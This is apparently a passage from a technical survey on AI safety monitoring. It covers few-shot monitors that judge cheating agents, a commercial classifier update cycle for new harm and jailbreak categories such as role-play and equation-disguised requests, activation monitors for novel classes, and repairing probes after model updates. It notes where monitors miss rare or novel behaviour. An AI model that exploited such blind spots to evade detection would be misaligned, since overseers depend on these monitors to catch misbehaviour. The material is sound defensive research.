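Once people have confirmed a candidate, they can give examples of it to a supervised monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of language models that judged agents' runs. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and its recall at a 5% false positive rate dropped from 86% to 58%. The examples may have focused it too narrowly on those six tricks.

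### From confirmed cases to a new class

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial product from the security company Sangfor Technologies, in which a small language model classifies conversations as harmful or harmless. The system finds what the model misses in customers' traffic and updates the model. It searches for new categories of harm using text embeddings, not activations.

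1. The system embeds each conversation and calculates its average cosine distance to the ten nearest training examples.
2. It keeps conversations whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the same measure among the training examples themselves.
3. It groups these conversations by similarity and passes on any cluster with at least 30 members.
4. Sangfor's security team decides whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.
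5. For a new kind of harm, language models write about 4,000 further examples, half of them harmless. The harmless ones are matched negatives. Advice to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas, has a counterpart that says to open the windows.
6. The system retrains the classifier on the new and old examples together. It releases the new version if performance on the new class is high enough and performance on every earlier one has held up.

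Even if traffic perfectly resembled the training data, 1% of conversations, or 10,000 in a million, would exceed the cut-off. The minimum cluster size keeps most of these away from reviewers, but it also delays the discovery of rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs ten times in a million conversations would take about three million conversations to produce 30 cases, even if every case exceeded the cut-off.

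Ming and colleagues followed six updates between April and June 2026. Three covered new categories of harm and the other three covered new jailbreak techniques, which people had collected from customers, tests and publications. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are real. A score of 100 is perfect.

| Threat, in order of training | Original classifier | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six |
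|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as equations | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The columns before and after each update serve as a test on held-out classes, and they show that most of the improvement came from examples of the missing class. Training on earlier threats raised the F1 score on later ones by only 3 to 11 points, while a threat's own update raised it by 11 to 74.

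The starting scores were low partly because the team built the tests from harmful conversations the classifier had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. The classifier also improved on attacks that the researchers reproduced from three published methods, but those test sets contain no harmless conversations, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than the original.

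An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours with the company's older manual process. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples were weak in that language too.

Adding only the cases that the old version got wrong can cause more false alarms. When Ming and colleagues trained a new classifier on just the gambling examples that the previous one had misclassified or classified with low confidence, it falsely flagged 8.8% of harmless test cases. Adding back some of the easy examples reduced that to 1.5%.

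The results provide much less evidence about finding new threats. Ming and colleagues report that they learned of new categories mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for gambling advice, and they didn't test the distance measure separately. A competing system, AdaptiveGuard, retrains only when its own detector flags an input as anomalous. The detector didn't flag the false claims about territory or the dangerous safety advice, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to them and scored 18.8 and 70.1 respectively.

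A developer could use the same cycle for an activation monitor by measuring distances between activations and retraining a probe. Retraining a probe takes far less computing than retraining a language model. With a system like GAVEL, the developer might only need to add a new rule if detectors for its elements already exist. Writing matched examples and judging clusters would take as much work as before.

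### Learning new classes while running

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, tested a similar cycle on a monitor that does read activations, though in image classifiers. It groups the training activations of each class into clusters. For a new image, it measures the distance to a cluster of the class that the network has chosen,

$$d = \max_i \frac{|c_i - p_i|}{r_i}$$

where $p$ is the new activation, $c$ the cluster's centre and $r_i$ the cluster's radius in direction $i$. If the centre is (2, 4), the radii are 1 and 2, and the new activation is (3.5, 5), the two ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the distance is 1.5. The monitor uses the nearest cluster and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1.

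A person then labels the image. If the network had classified it correctly, the system records a false alarm. Once fewer than 90% of the monitor's alarms are correct, the system moves the cluster centres and raises the threshold for the image's class. If the image belongs to an unknown class, the system stores it. Once it has enough images of that class (300 for handwritten digits), it trains a copy of the network to recognise the class and builds new clusters so that the monitor stops treating the class as unfamiliar.

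Each network could initially recognise about half the classes in its dataset. People could label up to 5% of the dataset's images in most tests, and up to 10% in the last test in the table.

| Images | Classes known at the end | Alarms that were correct | Accuracy of adapted network | Accuracy if trained on all classes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 of 10 | 81% | 97% | 99% |
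| Clothing | 9 of 10 | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| Animals and vehicles | 10 of 10 | 75% | 54% | 79% |
| Traffic signs | 37 of 43 | 67% | 87% | 88% |
| Letters and digits | 42 of 47 | 81% | 71% | 86% |

If the monitor flags fewer images for people to label, the system can learn fewer classes. On letters and digits, only 71% of the older box monitor's alarms were correct, but the system using it learned all 47 classes. People label only the images that the monitor flags, so a class that resembles a known one closely enough may never enter the training data. Also labelling a small random sample of images would help reveal such classes.

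The experiments were easy in one important respect, because about half of the incoming images belonged to unknown classes at the start. Lukina and colleagues leave rare novelties to future work. Collecting 300 cases of a behaviour that occurs in ten of every million conversations would take 30 million conversations, although Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that a probe can start learning from far fewer cases.

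### Keeping old detectors working

A developer who adds a class must also keep the existing detectors working as the monitored model changes. AUROC can understate the damage a model update does to a probe. Across all the updates Duan tested, the median AUROC of probes for high-stakes requests fell by only 0.014, but their median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

Duan also trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, so that a developer can check those first. Its inputs are available before anyone tests the updated model and include the type of update, the probe's layer and the distance between the average activations of the two classes. When a developer could recheck only 30% of the probes, this ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods. It also worked for types of update missing from its training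 data. On a model missing from that data, it barely improved on a table of past averages, but the study included only two models.

For Duan's label-free repair, the developer runs the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models and fits a map $A$ that turns each new activation $z'$ into an approximation of the old one, $z$:

$$Az' \approx z$$

The old probe then takes $Az'$ as input. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but most probes exceeded it. Probes for personal data returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan mismatched the pairs of activations, the map made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

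One map works for every probe at the same layer, but it only restores a probe's ability to detect what it could already detect. If fine-tuning gives the model a new way to misbehave, as happened with GPT-5.1's calculator trick, someone still has to find the first case of it.
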